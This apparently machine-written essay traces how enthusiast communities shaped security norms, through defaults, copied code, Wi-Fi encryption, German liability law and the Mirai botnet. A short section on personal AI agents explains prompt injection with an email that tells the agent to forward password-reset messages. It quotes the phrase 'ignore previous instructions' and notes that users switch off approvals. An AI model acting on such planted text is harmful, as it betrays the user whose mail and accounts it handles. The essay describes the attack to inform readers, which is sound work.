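# How enthusiast communities set de facto safety norms for new AI tools

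## How a hobby community comes to have safety norms

A new computing tool usually reaches hobbyists before any company has a policy on it or any legislature has passed a law about it. These first users work out how to install the tool, what it may access, and which of its warnings they can dismiss. Later users learn mostly from them, through installation guides, forum answers, configuration files and videos. The habits that spread this way become de facto safety norms, which most users follow even though no authority issued them.

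An enthusiast community is made up of the hobbyists and early adopters who use a tool before it becomes a mass product and teach others to use it, and the writers and video makers they follow. Such communities influenced how people secured, or failed to secure, home Wi-Fi, internet cameras, jailbroken phones and browser extensions. They now do the same for AI programs that write code or manage a person's email and files.

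### What people do and what they say one should do

A safety norm is what members of a community ordinarily do about a risk and expect others to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri bases her account of norms on two kinds of expectation. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Norms in the Wild* describes them as empirical expectations, about how people behave, and normative expectations, about what people think one ought to do. A person's wish to follow the rule depends on both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, people's beliefs about what is right match their behavior only where they prefer to conform and believe that others will conform.

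The two kinds of expectation can conflict. A forum may agree that everyone should change the password on a new camera even though hardly anyone does, and a newcomer who watches the others will learn to leave it alone. Bicchieri uses the term "social norm" only for rules that rest on both kinds of expectation, and calls a habit that rests only on what others do a descriptive norm. Many hobbyist habits are descriptive in this sense, including keeping the default password, since nobody scolds a user for choosing a stronger one.

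### Why early habits last

Around 1990, Wendy Mackay studied how staff at two research sites shared the customization files they used to tailor their software. *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* reports that a small percentage of people did most of the sharing. Some were highly skilled engineers, usually the first to try new software, who broadcast their files without checking whether they suited anyone else. Others had less technical skill but more interest in their colleagues, and adapted files to what those colleagues needed. Mackay concluded that each organization established and maintained informal norms through this sharing.

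Mackay's dissertation, *Users and Customizable Software*, offers one reason such norms persist: the file records a pattern of use, which goes on influencing behavior. An engineer may pick a loose setting while experimenting on a spare machine. Years later, someone else may run the same file on a machine that matters without knowing that anyone chose the setting, and have little reason to open the file as long as it works.

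Later users pick up early habits from configuration files, tutorials and code samples. They also adopt habits because they come with the product's default settings, because admired users show their setups in public, and because nothing bad seems to have happened to anyone.

### The shipped default

A default is the setting a product has if its user changes nothing. The uptake of two-factor authentication suggests how few people change defaults. This feature asks for a code or a tap on a phone in addition to a password. Large online services began offering it around 2011 and mostly left it to users to turn on. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that at most 6.4 percent of Google users had turned it on by 2015, and fewer than 10 percent by 2018. At Dropbox, the figure was below 1 percent in 2016.

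People may have decided that two-factor authentication isn't worth the nuisance, so low take-up does not by itself prove inertia. But the nuisance is modest. Researchers analyzed millions of login records at two American universities that required employees to use two-factor authentication, and estimated that it took the average user tens of minutes a year.

Golla and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could get people to change a default, in experiments on Facebook with an average of 622,419 users each. Messages that stressed the user's own responsibility for security raised the number of people who clicked to turn the feature on by over 30 percent. Including the user's name raised it by 26.5 percent. These are relative increases in clicks, so if 10 people in 1,000 click on a plain message, 13 click on the more persuasive one and the other 987 keep the default.

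People seem to keep defaults partly because they do not stop to think about them. In *To Self-Persuade or be Persuaded*, Krsek, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) had some participants write reflectively about their privacy settings. When these participants then saw Facebook's suggested default, they rejected it and unknowingly chose what experts recommend.

### The copied recipe

The best evidence on copying comes from programmers using Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site where developers post working code for one another. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe a laboratory experiment, first published in 2016, with 54 Android developers, most of them students. Each developer had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four small programming tasks. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, another only two books, and the last any source it liked.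 The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task, and they did not mention security when they introduced the study to participants.

The group using Stack Overflow solved 67 percent of the tasks, compared with 40 percent for the group using the official documentation. But 51.4 percent of the Stack Overflow group's working solutions were secure, compared with 65.5 percent in the free-choice group, 73 percent in the book group and 85.7 percent in the documentation group.

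In raw counts, however, the Stack Overflow and documentation groups each produced 18 working, secure solutions. The Stack Overflow group produced another 17 that worked but were insecure, and the documentation group only 3. On these numbers, the official manual did not lead to more secure code. Its readers more often ended up with no working code, where Stack Overflow users had code that ran but was insecure.

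Some participants knew that what they were doing was insecure. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and pasted the snippet anyway, a clear example of the gap between the two kinds of norm. In 79 percent of tasks, the participants, who were thinking aloud, never mentioned security. The sample was small and the deadlines artificial, so the exact percentages should not be given much weight. Still, the 14 professionals wrote code that was no more secure than the students' code. The original paper, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, also reports that a check of 200,000 apps from Google's store found many of the same mistakes.

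In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how widely such recipes spread. They extracted the security-related code from Android discussions on Stack Overflow, labeled 1,360 snippets by hand, and trained a classifier that marked 1,161 of 3,834 distinct snippets as insecure. Then they searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for code with the same structure. They found matches in 15.4 percent of the apps, and 97.9 percent of those contained at least one insecure snippet.

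That second figure comes mostly from one snippet, which appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941. Apps normally check a server's certificate to confirm that they are connected to the real server, such as a bank's, and not an impostor. The snippet replaces the component that does this with one that doesn't check the certificate, so anyone able to intercept the connection can pose as the server. People presumably used it because it made the error message go away and let the app run.

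A match does not establish where a developer got the code. Among apps with insecure code for encrypted connections, 182,659 matched code in a Stack Overflow question and only 22,040 matched code in an answer. Some developers may have copied the code from a question, but it is at least as likely that they and the person asking had all taken it from another page. The insecure code spread either way, but the study provides stronger evidence of how common it was than of how much Stack Overflow contributed.

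Copying code can also spread a default setting. Fischer and colleagues found snippets of under five lines that set the programming library's encryption to "AES" and specify nothing else. The library then defaults to a weak mode called ECB. Anyone who copies those lines gets a setting they didn't choose, and perhaps the original poster didn't choose it either.

Votes and comments have a mixed record of correcting a community's bad advice. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure answers scored lower on average than secure ones, but that insecure answers with a security warning attached scored higher than those without one. Acar and colleagues read the 41 relevant threads that their participants had opened. Ten offered only insecure code, and in seven of those nobody discussed the consequences. Help Net Security's *Secure coding in Java* describes research at Virginia Tech in which correct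 fixes were sometimes less visible because the people who posted them had low reputation scores on the site. Search engines can add to the problem. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure examples reached Google's top results and drew more clicks than secure ones.

### The admired user

People also copy what they see others do. In *A Typology of Perceived Triggers for End-User Security and Privacy Behaviors*, Das, Dabbish and Hong (2019) asked 852 people what had led to 1,947 recent actions they had taken for their security or privacy. Social triggers, such as having a conversation or seeing what someone else did, were the most common. In earlier interviews, Das, Kim and colleagues (2014) found that the visibility of security features in use mattered a great deal and helped to spread good habits and discourage bad ones.

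In a Facebook experiment that measured this effect, Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014, *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*) showed 50,000 users one of eight announcements about optional security features. Seven mentioned in different ways that friends used the features, and one did not. The most effective version gave the number of friends, and 37 percent more people looked at the features after seeing it than after seeing the announcement that did not mention friends. Among those who looked, the two groups adopted the features at the same rate. Overall adoption was higher because more people had looked, and there is no sign that the friends' example made anyone easier to convince after that.

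A second study, which the same group published in 2015, found a more complicated pattern among 1.5 million Facebook users, according to Sauvik Das's dissertation, *Social Cybersecurity*. For two of the three security features it followed, login notifications and Facebook's version of two-factor authentication, having some friends who used the feature made a person less likely to use it. The effect turned positive only when a great many friends did. The third feature, Trusted Contacts, let users name friends who could vouch for them if they lost access to their account. It spread in the usual way, with people more likely to adopt it the more of their friends used it.

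Das suggests an explanation in *The paranoia-disaffiliation hypothesis*. The first people to adopt a precaution tend to be unusually worried about security, so others see them as paranoid and come to associate the precaution with paranoia. Das acknowledges that nobody had tested this in a randomized experiment. The 2015 data are observational, and people with a few security-minded friends may differ from others in ways unrelated to stigma.

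If Das is right, enthusiasts can spread a shortcut more easily than a precaution, because a precaution is mostly invisible and its early adopters look fussy. An expert who publicly shows a tool running at full speed with its protections off looks skilled. But the Facebook studies covered friends and protective features, not admired strangers or risky settings. Krsek and colleagues did find that strangers' behavior can influence privacy choices, which gives slight support for extending the argument to strangers.

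### The absence of visible harm

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch when rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA kept launching and attributed it to what she called the normalization of deviance. After each instance of damage, engineers investigated and applied a fix. The shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. At each review, the last accepted level of damage became the standard, so the limit could move a long way without anyone deciding to move it. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said that behavior that looks deviant to outsiders can become normal to people inside an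 organization.

*Normalization of deviance* (Luu, 2015) applied the idea to software companies, using anecdotes from Luu's own working life. In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied it to AI, arguing that companies let the output of AI models trigger consequential actions even though it is unreliable and open to manipulation. Because nothing usually goes wrong, people drop their checks, confusing "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." The programmer Simon Willison quotes this argument at length and endorses it in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger was writing about vendors and organizations. Hobbyists have even fewer safeguards, since they have no launch review and nobody records near misses.

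A serious objection is that a habit which has caused no incidents may be safe enough. Precautions take time, and many warnings are false alarms. People also tend to speak of normalized deviance only after a disaster, when the risk looks obvious, and they rarely write about the thousands of ignored warnings that led to nothing.

A longer record without serious harm is stronger evidence that a tool is safe. Suppose each use carries the same independent chance *p* of serious harm. The probability of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once *p* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. A hobbyist with 300 harm-free sessions can therefore be fairly confident that the risk is below 1 in 100 per session, but cannot rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 people with one session a day would suffer about 100 incidents daily. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's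 last launch, a record compatible with a failure rate as high as about 12 percent.

A whole community's experience could settle the matter where one person's cannot, if victims notice the harm and report it. But people often see no sign that their passwords have been stolen or their files copied. The calculation also assumes a constant risk, which is reasonable for accidents but poor for attacks, because attackers become interested in a tool once enough people use it. So the objection is strongest where harm is accidental, visible and widely reported, and much weaker where the harm would have to come from an attacker who has not yet had a reason to act.

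### Personal agents and prompt injection

A personal agent is an AI program that acts for one person through that person's files, accounts and devices. OpenClaw is the best known among hobbyists. The attack that most concerns its users is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in text the AI will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the AI follows them. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarize the day's mail when one message says to forward all password-reset emails to a certain address. The language model receives the user's request and the stranger's sentence as the same kind of text, and it may act on both. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) mentions models that give way to attacks as crude as "ignore previous instructions," and others that accept from a picture of a billboard what they would refuse as typed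 text. Vendors can block particular tricks, but the internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla, writing as ekr (2026), states that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk entirely. Users therefore have to limit what the agent can reach and approve its actions one at a time, but enthusiasts often switch the approvals off, which users call "YOLO mode."

### How to compare one case with another

Wi-Fi routers and AI agents have little in common technically, but for both we can ask which setting was risky and what spread it. A bad default needs a different fix from a bad tutorial, though the two often occur together, as with the ECB snippets.

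The person who takes a risk is often not the one harmed by it. Fischer and colleagues found insecure code snippets from Stack Overflow in 4,243 finance apps, most of whose customers had probably never heard of the site. When the harm falls on strangers, the community that spread the habit may continue to believe it has caused none.

An intervention is something that may change a norm, and four kinds recur. The manufacturer can change the default, which alters what people do without persuading them. An incident can become public and end the impression that nothing ever goes wrong. A platform policy is a rule imposed by whoever controls distribution or access, such as an extension store or a company that supplies an AI model. Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm or answer to a regulator for it, and it can move the cost back to someone able to prevent the harm.

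The last question is what changed afterward, and by what measure. Facebook's announcements look successful if measured by how many people explored a feature, but much less so if measured by whether those people became readier to adopt it. One learns little about the older devices still running in people's homes by counting the new ones that ship with a safe setting. And if a new default, a scandal and a new law all arrive in the same year, one cannot tell which of them reduced the number of unsafe devices from the drop alone.

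## Home Wi-Fi: from open networks to preset passwords

Manufacturers sold early home Wi-Fi routers with two risky defaults. The wireless network had no encryption, so anyone within range could join it. The settings page had an administrator password, such as "admin", that was the same on every unit of a model and easy to look up. Both defaults made setup simple, so a buyer could be online within minutes of plugging in the router.

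On an unencrypted network, a neighbor or someone in a parked car could use the owner's internet connection and read whatever the household sent without further encryption, which at the time included most web pages and much email. Hottell, Carter and Deniszczuk (2006), in *Predictors of Home-Based Wireless Security*, add that a stranger could send spam, attack other computers or download child pornography, and then drive away. Any investigation would lead to the owner's address.

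A stranger who also knew the administrator password could take over the router. Hottell and colleagues describe an attack on its DNS settings. DNS translates a name, such as a bank's web address, into the numerical address of a machine. An attacker who pointed the router to a false DNS server could send everyone in the house who typed the bank's address to an imitation site that collected their passwords.

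Poorly secured routers also put neighbors at risk. In *WiFi networks and malware epidemiology*, Hu and colleagues (2009) used the locations and encryption status of routers in seven US urban areas to simulate the spread of a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. In an earlier version of the study, Hu and colleagues (2007) explain that the worm passed directly between routers within radio range, getting in through default or weak passwords and flaws in WEP, the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi.

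### Wardrivers and firmware writers

A Wi-Fi router broadcasts its network's name and whether the network uses encryption. In the early 2000s, hobbyists began driving around with laptops and recording these broadcasts, a practice they called wardriving. CRN's *Many Wireless Networks Lack Security* describes an 800-mile drive on which a hobbyist named Outmesguine found that only a third of networks used encryption and nearly 40 percent still had all their factory settings.

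Wardrivers soon pooled their results. *A War Driving Experience* (Geier, 2006) reports that thousands of volunteers joined the WorldWide WarDrive, which published statistics for 2002, 2003 and 2004 to make owners aware of the problem. WiGLE, a public database that began in 2001, still accepts volunteers' recordings.

Hobbyists had a rule that they could map networks but not use them. On WiGLE's forum, a newcomer who had connected to several unencrypted networks asked why the internet didn't work. The reply, in *How do you read the maps?*, was that connecting without permission was almost certainly a crime. The general public was less strict. *Home Wi-Fi Users Recognise Security* (MarkJ, 2006) reports a survey in which 12 percent of people admitted using a neighbor's network and one in three had used someone else's while traveling.

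WiGLE's *What is This Thing For?* credits wardriving with educating users and pressuring manufacturers. WiGLE is not a neutral source, and the industry also had commercial reasons to change. eWeek's *Nosy Wi-Fi Neighbors* points out that internet providers lost money when neighbors shared one subscription.

Other hobbyists rewrote the router's software, or firmware. After Linksys released the source code for its popular WRT54G router in 2003, volunteers developed replacements such as OpenWrt and DD-WRT. These added features and often received updates after the manufacturer had stopped issuing its own, but they helped only people willing to replace the software on a working router.

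### The case for leaving a network open

Some enthusiasts thought open networks were a good thing. The best-known was the security expert Bruce Schneier, who ran one at home and considered it basic politeness to guests. In *Steal This Wi-Fi*, Schneier (2008) argues that a laptop has to be safe on airport and café networks, where its owner can't control the security. A laptop that meets that standard is also safe on an open network at home, and securing the home network still leaves an unsafe laptop at risk.

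Schneier also doubted that criminals would bother. There were five coffee shops with open networks within a mile of his house, and a spammer would rather sit in one of those than in a cold car. If someone did commit a crime over his connection, he would have a good defense, because anyone could have used it. Blaming an intruder would be harder if the network had a password.

Lawyers whom Schneier consulted were more worried. They warned that police might seize an innocent owner's computers, and that people sued for sharing music often settle because fighting is expensive. Schneier replied that the record industry had filed about 26,000 lawsuits when there were more than 15 million downloaders, or fewer than 2 lawsuits for every 1,000 downloaders.

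Schneier weighed these small risks against a benefit to other people that hardly burdens the owner. A visitor can look up directions, or a neighbor can get online when their own connection fails. Mac Síthigh (2009), in *Law in the Last Mile*, likewise concluded that the law needlessly restricted a practice that was good for society. A writer at Boing Boing (2008) had run open networks in five cities since the late 1990s without any of the predicted trouble, though one person's experience cannot rule out a rare disaster. The argument about eavesdropping has become stronger since then, because most websites now encrypt their traffic.

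The security analyst Rich Mogull published a rebuttal the same day, *Why You Shouldn't Run An Open Wireless Network Like Bruce* (Rich, 2008). He suggests that Schneier "might want to stick to encryption," but he has no objection to free access itself and considers opening part of a home network. The weakness in Schneier's case is that it depends on every device in the house being secure on its own. An expert could arrange that, but a family with shared folders, an old printer and a router whose password was still "admin" could not, and an open network let strangers reach all three.

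One solution was to share the connection without sharing the home network. Schneier praised a company called Fon, whose routers ran a secure network for the owner and an open one for everyone else. In Germany, volunteer groups called Freifunk ("free radio") built the same separation into their own firmware. Their routers also relay each other's traffic, so a neighborhood can share a few internet connections.

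### How encryption spread

Forta (2005), in *WiGLE Breaks The 2,000,000 Mark*, reported WiGLE's totals in January 2005, and *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* (2025) gives a recent figure. A bicycle survey by the security company Sophos (2014) and an analysis by its competitor Kaspersky, which ISPreview (2016) reported, fall between those dates. Malone, Murphy and Duffy, in *Wi-Fi Deployment in Dublin*, surveyed the suburb of Clontarf in 2002 and again twenty years later.

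| Year | Networks surveyed | Share using encryption | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Clontarf, Dublin | 14% (3 of 21) | Malone and colleagues |
| 2005 | WiGLE database | 47% | Forta |
| 2006 | Homes in a US college town | 61% | Hottell and colleagues |
| 2014 | Downtown San Diego | 82% | Sophos |
| 2016 | 31 million hotspots worldwide | 78% | ISPreview |
| 2022 | Clontarf, Dublin | 96% (13,004 of 13,570) | Malone and colleagues |
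| 2025 | WiGLE database | At least 75% (WPA2 or WPA3 only) | *Noisy Networks, Nosy Neighbors* |

The rows cannot be read as a single trend because each survey covered different networks. The San Diego and worldwide samples include cafés and hotels that leave their networks open on purpose. The 2025 figure is a minimum because it counts only the newer encryption standards, WPA2 and WPA3. WiGLE also lacks the encryption type for some networks. *In Numeris Veritas* (2025) found no encryption type recorded for 10 percent of the industrial networks it examined, perhaps because the site withholds the information in some regions.

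Volunteer data also have a built-in bias. In *Wi-Fi Wardriving Studies Must Account for Important Statistical Issues*, Oughton, Kusuma and colleagues (2021) collected 332,196 network IDs in England and compared their density with a model based on national statistics. A wardriver on the street mostly detects networks on the lowest floors and misses many in tall buildings. Most surveys are also done only once, so they reveal little about change. Malone and colleagues largely avoided that problem by following roughly the same routes twice, although their 2002 sample was tiny.

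These biases could shift any single figure by several points, but they can hardly explain a rise from 14 to 96 percent. However, wardriving records do not show why a network is open, so a generous owner like Schneier looks the same as a careless one. They also do not show whether an encrypted network has a strong password.

Open networks still exist. Kaspersky (2026) reported in June that 17 percent of more than 84,000 networks in three Mexican cities had weak encryption or none.

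### Warnings and preset keys

California tried to solve the problem with warnings. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2415* (2006) cited a December 2005 survey in which 26 percent of homes had a wireless network and 47 percent of those did not encrypt it. The governor signed the bill in September 2006, according to Internet News' *California Law to Require Wi-Fi Warnings* (2006).

The law applied to home and small-office routers made from October 1, 2007. Under the California Code's *Network Security* (2010), a manufacturer could comply in any of four ways:

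- a security warning in the setup software
- a warning sticker that the buyer had to remove before using the router
- some other protection that explained the risk and required the buyer to act
- protection that was already on when the buyer first used the router

A sticker therefore satisfied the law, just as working encryption did. In *Securing Wireless Networks with Stickers*, Schneier (2006) asked readers whether anyone thought the law would do any good.

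The law came too late to explain the early rise in encryption. Geier found that the share of encrypted networks had doubled between the 2004 WorldWide WarDrive and Geier's own 2006 drive, though the two covered different places. California didn't stand out later either. Seven years after the law took effect, 18 percent of the networks in Sophos's San Diego survey were still open, not far below Kaspersky's worldwide figure of 22 percent. The law may have encouraged some manufacturers to turn encryption on, but we would need to know which of the four options they chose to tell whether it did.

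There is much better evidence that the router itself made a difference. Hottell and colleagues recorded 2,443 home networks in 59 neighborhoods and tested whether education, income or housing density predicted encryption. None of them did, and together they explained about 1 percent of the variation. What mattered was the type of router:

- Of 340 routers made by 2Wire, which had a setup program that guided the buyer through turning on encryption, 97 percent used it.
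- Of 57 Linksys routers that could set up encryption after two button presses, 88 percent used it.
- Of the remaining 2,046 routers, 55 percent used it.

Hottell told a reporter that defaults "are king," according to Espiner (2006). Telephone companies supplied many 2Wire routers with broadband subscriptions, so those customers did not choose them for security. This lessens the concern that careful people bought the safer brands and made them look more effective than they were. A bigger limitation is that the researchers recognized 2Wire routers by their factory network names and would have missed any that owners had renamed.

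Rajiv Shah and Christian Sandvig reached a similar conclusion in a 2008 paper, using an online database of routers and a survey of parts of Chicago. ianG (2013) quotes the paper's abstract in *RSA recommends against use of its own products*. When a manufacturer set a default, 96 to 99 percent of users kept it, but when experts urged users to change the same settings, only 28 to 57 percent did. Unlike Hottell and colleagues, Shah and Sandvig saw signs that people in poorer and less educated areas changed defaults less often, but they did not consider this conclusive.

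Manufacturers and internet providers later shipped routers with encryption on and a different key printed on each label. The change did not reach routers already in people's homes. *Not All ISPs Equally Secure Home Users* found that BT, the largest British provider, gave new customers well-configured routers, yet more of its customers' networks still used broken WEP encryption than those of most other large providers.

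### Germany tries liability

German courts tested whether making owners liable would change how they secured their networks. The first major case concerned the song "Sommer unseres Lebens", which someone had shared over a private Wi-Fi connection while the connection's owner was on vacation. According to hotsplots (2010), a Frankfurt appeals court ruled in 2008 that the owner was not liable. On May 12, 2010, the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, largely reversed that decision. Schweda (2010) reports in *BGH Finds WLAN Operator Liable* that the court granted the record company an injunction against the owner.

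The title of EDRi's *German supreme court fines owner of open WiFi network* (2010) is misleading, because the court imposed no fine and the network was not open. According to IRIS, a media-law newsletter, the network's encryption was adequate for 2006, when the infringement took place. The owner's mistake was to keep the manufacturer's password when private users were already expected to choose a secure one of their own.

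The legal basis was *Störerhaftung*, under which a person who contributes to someone else's infringement, even unintentionally, may have to prevent a repeat and pay the cost of the rights holder's formal warning. brainguide's *Haftung des Anschlussinhabers für sein WLAN* notes that Wi-Fi owners could be liable even if they had seen no earlier signs of misuse.

The 2010 decision raised a problem for people whose routers came with an individual key, because that key was also a password set by the manufacturer. In November 2016, in case I ZR 220/15, the same court decided that they could keep the preset key. When buying the router, an owner had to check that it used current encryption and had its own sufficiently long key. The court accepted the safer default as a reasonable way to meet the owner's duty of care. It did not make manufacturers pay when their keys turned out to be weak.

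Courts were also deciding what people who shared their networks owed to rights holders. JD Supra describes a May 2016 ruling that private owners generally need not warn adult guests against illegal file sharing. That September, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered a shop that offered free Wi-Fi. It held in *Urteil in der Rechtssache C-484/14* (2016) that the shopkeeper was not liable for a user's infringement, but that a court could order the shop to protect the network with a password.

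Parliament then largely abolished *Störerhaftung* for Wi-Fi operators from October 13, 2017, according to the German Tourism Association in DTV's *Internetnutzung durch Gäste* (2018).

Some evidence suggests that German owners were unusually careful. Securelist's *Research on unsecured Wi-Fi networks across the world*, which presents Kaspersky's 2016 data, found that 84.91 percent of German hotspots used WPA or WPA2, the highest share in Western Europe. In France, 40.14 percent had WEP or no encryption. These figures fit the idea that liability led German owners to secure their networks, but they cover only one point in time, and there is no German figure from before 2010 for comparison. French providers' routers also commonly broadcast a second, open network for other subscribers, which would make France look less secure. And German routers with preset keys would have raised the share of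 encrypted networks even if no owner had heard of the ruling.

Businesses found ways to avoid liability without closing their networks. On the day of the 2010 ruling, hotsplots' *Aktuelles Bundesgerichtshof-Urteil zu drahtlosem Internetzugang* (2010) advertised a service for hotels and cafés that routed guests' traffic through a VPN, an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. Some Freifunk groups used VPNs for the same purpose. A rights holder tracing a download would then find the server's address instead of the café's or volunteer's.

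Caution about sharing Wi-Fi continued after liability ended. The government predicted in a 2015 bill (Bundestag *Drucksache 18/6745*) that greater legal certainty would lead more people to offer Wi-Fi. Yet DTV's *Internetnutzung durch Gäste* (2024) still advises people who rent out vacation homes to keep guests' access separate from their own in the connection logs. Hosts no longer have to pay for a guest's infringement, but they may need to show that they did not commit it themselves.

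### Why administrator passwords and updates lagged

In the United States, regulators turned to administrator passwords long after Wi-Fi encryption had become common. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against the router maker ASUS in 2016. The agency alleged that ASUS had advertised its routers as secure while shipping them with "admin" as both username and password. A feature that put customers' files online also had flaws, and intruders had gained access to more than 12,900 customers' storage devices. ASUS agreed to 20 years of independent security audits.

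The FTC sued another manufacturer, D-Link, in 2017 over poor security in its routers and cameras. A judge dismissed part of the case because the FTC had not identified actual harm to customers. D-Link settled in 2019 by agreeing to a security program with outside assessments.

Routers on sale a few years later still had similar faults. For *Exposed by Default* (2024), Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues bought 40 routers from 14 brands and tested their default settings. Of the twelve that worked without any setup, five had an open Wi-Fi network, and six had no administrator password or a trivial one such as "admin" or "password". Those six included one of the three ASUS models in the study and two of the four D-Link models.

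Fourteen of the 40 routers, including all three from ASUS, downloaded updates insecurely, so an attacker on the connection could replace the update file. The researchers bought some of the routers in China, so the results do not prove that either company broke its agreement with the FTC. The results do suggest that the FTC cases had not removed the old defaults from the two companies' products.

Surveys show a smaller gap in how often users change the two passwords, at least among people who set up their own routers. For *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) received 321 responses to a Chinese questionnaire and 71 to an English one. Of those who configured their own routers, 93 percent in the Chinese survey and 92 percent in the English one had changed the Wi-Fi password, and 85 and 77 percent had changed the administrator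 password. When a provider's technician had set up the provider's router, only 40 and 30 percent had changed the administrator password.

The researchers estimate that 91 percent of the routers ran with default settings, although many owners of those routers had changed a Wi-Fi password. The estimate assumes that technicians leave the defaults alone. The participants were mostly acquaintances of the researchers and people those acquaintances knew, and they were better educated than the general public, so most households' habits may be worse.

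Encryption had several advantages over the administrator password. An owner sees the Wi-Fi key whenever a new phone or laptop joins the network, but may never open the settings page. Internet providers could gain subscribers by keeping neighbors off a customer's connection, but not by strengthening the administrator password. Once a network was encrypted, changing the administrator password seemed less urgent because a stranger had to get past the Wi-Fi key first. That protection fails if a guest or an infected laptop is already on the network.

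Wardrivers could also count encrypted networks from the street, but they couldn't check whether a router still accepted the password "admin" without trying to log in, which their own rule forbade. As a result, there was never a public tally like WiGLE's to show customers and legislators how common default administrator passwords were. Lawmakers began to ban shared default passwords only after the Mirai malware used them to take over cameras and routers in 2016.

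Updates are harder still, because the manufacturer has to keep finding and fixing flaws after the sale, and the router has to install each fix. Ye and colleagues found that, among people who had never updated their router or didn't know about updates, 41 percent in the Chinese survey and 23 percent in the English one would click "Cancel" if the router offered an update during setup. The researchers recommend that routers install updates automatically unless the owner opts out, but even this protects a household only while the manufacturer keeps issuing updates.

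## Cameras, recorders and hobby computers: the default password

In August 2016, malware called Mirai began taking over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers by logging in with their manufacturers' default passwords. Its operators combined the devices into a botnet, a network of machines controlled as a group, and used it to overwhelm websites and companies with traffic.

Mirai came out of the business of running servers for the game Minecraft. Two of its three creators had founded a firm that sold game servers protection from floods of traffic, according to *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026) by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed devices. The firm caused floods itself and then offered to stop them.

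### Why 62 logins were enough

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April et al., 2017) describes how an infected device contacted random internet addresses, looking for machines that answered on Telnet, an old protocol for typing commands to a remote computer. When a machine answered, the infected device tried ten username and password combinations, drawn at random from a list of 62. If a combination worked, the infected device sent the machine's address and login to a server. Another program then logged in and installed a version of Mirai that suited the machine. The new copy began its own search while it waited for orders to attack.

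A list of 62 guesses worked on these devices because manufacturers gave every unit of a model the same login, so one guess could open all the units that still had it. The same list would rarely open an account whose owner had chosen the password. Some defaults were complex. "7ujMko0vizxv", which worked on cameras made by Dahua, would be hard to guess, but anyone who learned it from one camera could use it on others that still had it.

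Mirai drew only ten of its 62 logins on each visit, but this did not protect a device for long. If all 62 were equally likely to be drawn, a device that used one of them had about a 16 percent chance of infection per visit. The chance after *n* visits is 1 − (52/62)ⁿ, which reaches about 95 percent at 17 visits. The addresses that Antonakakis and colleagues monitored received an average of more than 100 Mirai probes each per day, so 17 visits would have taken only a few hours.

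On September 30, 2016, one of Mirai's creators posted its source code on Hack Forums, a discussion site. Others copied it and added their own passwords. Antonakakis and colleagues collected 371 different passwords from Mirai and its variants, and traced them to 84 devices or manufacturers.

### How researchers counted the infected devices

The researchers combined several sources covering the seven months to the end of February 2017. The most important was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses set aside for recording unsolicited traffic. Mirai's probes were easy to recognize because each carried a number, normally random, that matched its destination address. The telescope received 116.2 billion packets with this match, compared with the roughly 86 expected by chance.

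These came from 55.4 million addresses, but internet providers often give a customer a new address, so one camera could appear many times. To avoid counting the same device repeatedly, the researchers counted how many devices were scanning at the start of each hour. They identified the products with internet-wide scans and collected copies of the malware with honeypots, which are computers set up to look like vulnerable devices.

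Mirai infected 834 devices in its first minute and nearly 65,000 in its first 20 hours. In September 2016 the total settled at 200,000 to 300,000. It briefly reached about 600,000 at the end of November because a new variant had begun to exploit a flaw in the remote-management system of some home routers, not because of default passwords. By late February the total had fallen to about 100,000.

A few manufacturers made many of the devices the researchers could identify. Dahua's products made up 36.4 percent of the responses from infected addresses with an encrypted web page, and D-Link's made up 37.9 percent of those with a file-transfer service. These shares are rough, because the scans revealed the type or maker of the device in less than a third of all responses. Still, a handful of companies could have protected a large share of the devices available to the botnet by changing their defaults.

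### The harm fell on other people

Between late September 2016 and the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets. Half the targets were in the United States, which was not among the ten countries with the most infected devices. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam together had more than 40 percent of the infected devices.

In September, Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the average for recorded attacks on the site. In October it disrupted Dyn, which provided DNS service to companies including Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attackers were probably targeting Sony's PlayStation network, which also used Dyn, and disrupted the other sites as a side effect.

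The owner of an infected camera had little reason to notice any of this, so a factory password looked harmless to anyone who judged by their own experience. Most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes per second while scanning, far too little to slow a home connection. Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the old password in place, so the device could soon be infected again. An owner who did learn of the problem would have had to spend an evening changing settings, mainly for the benefit of strangers.

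The November variant was different because it harmed the owners of the routers. Censys reports that more than 900,000 customers of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telephone company, lost their internet connection. The company could update their routers automatically and fixed them quickly, so customers had to do very little. It also had a strong reason to hurry, since these customers were paying it for a connection.

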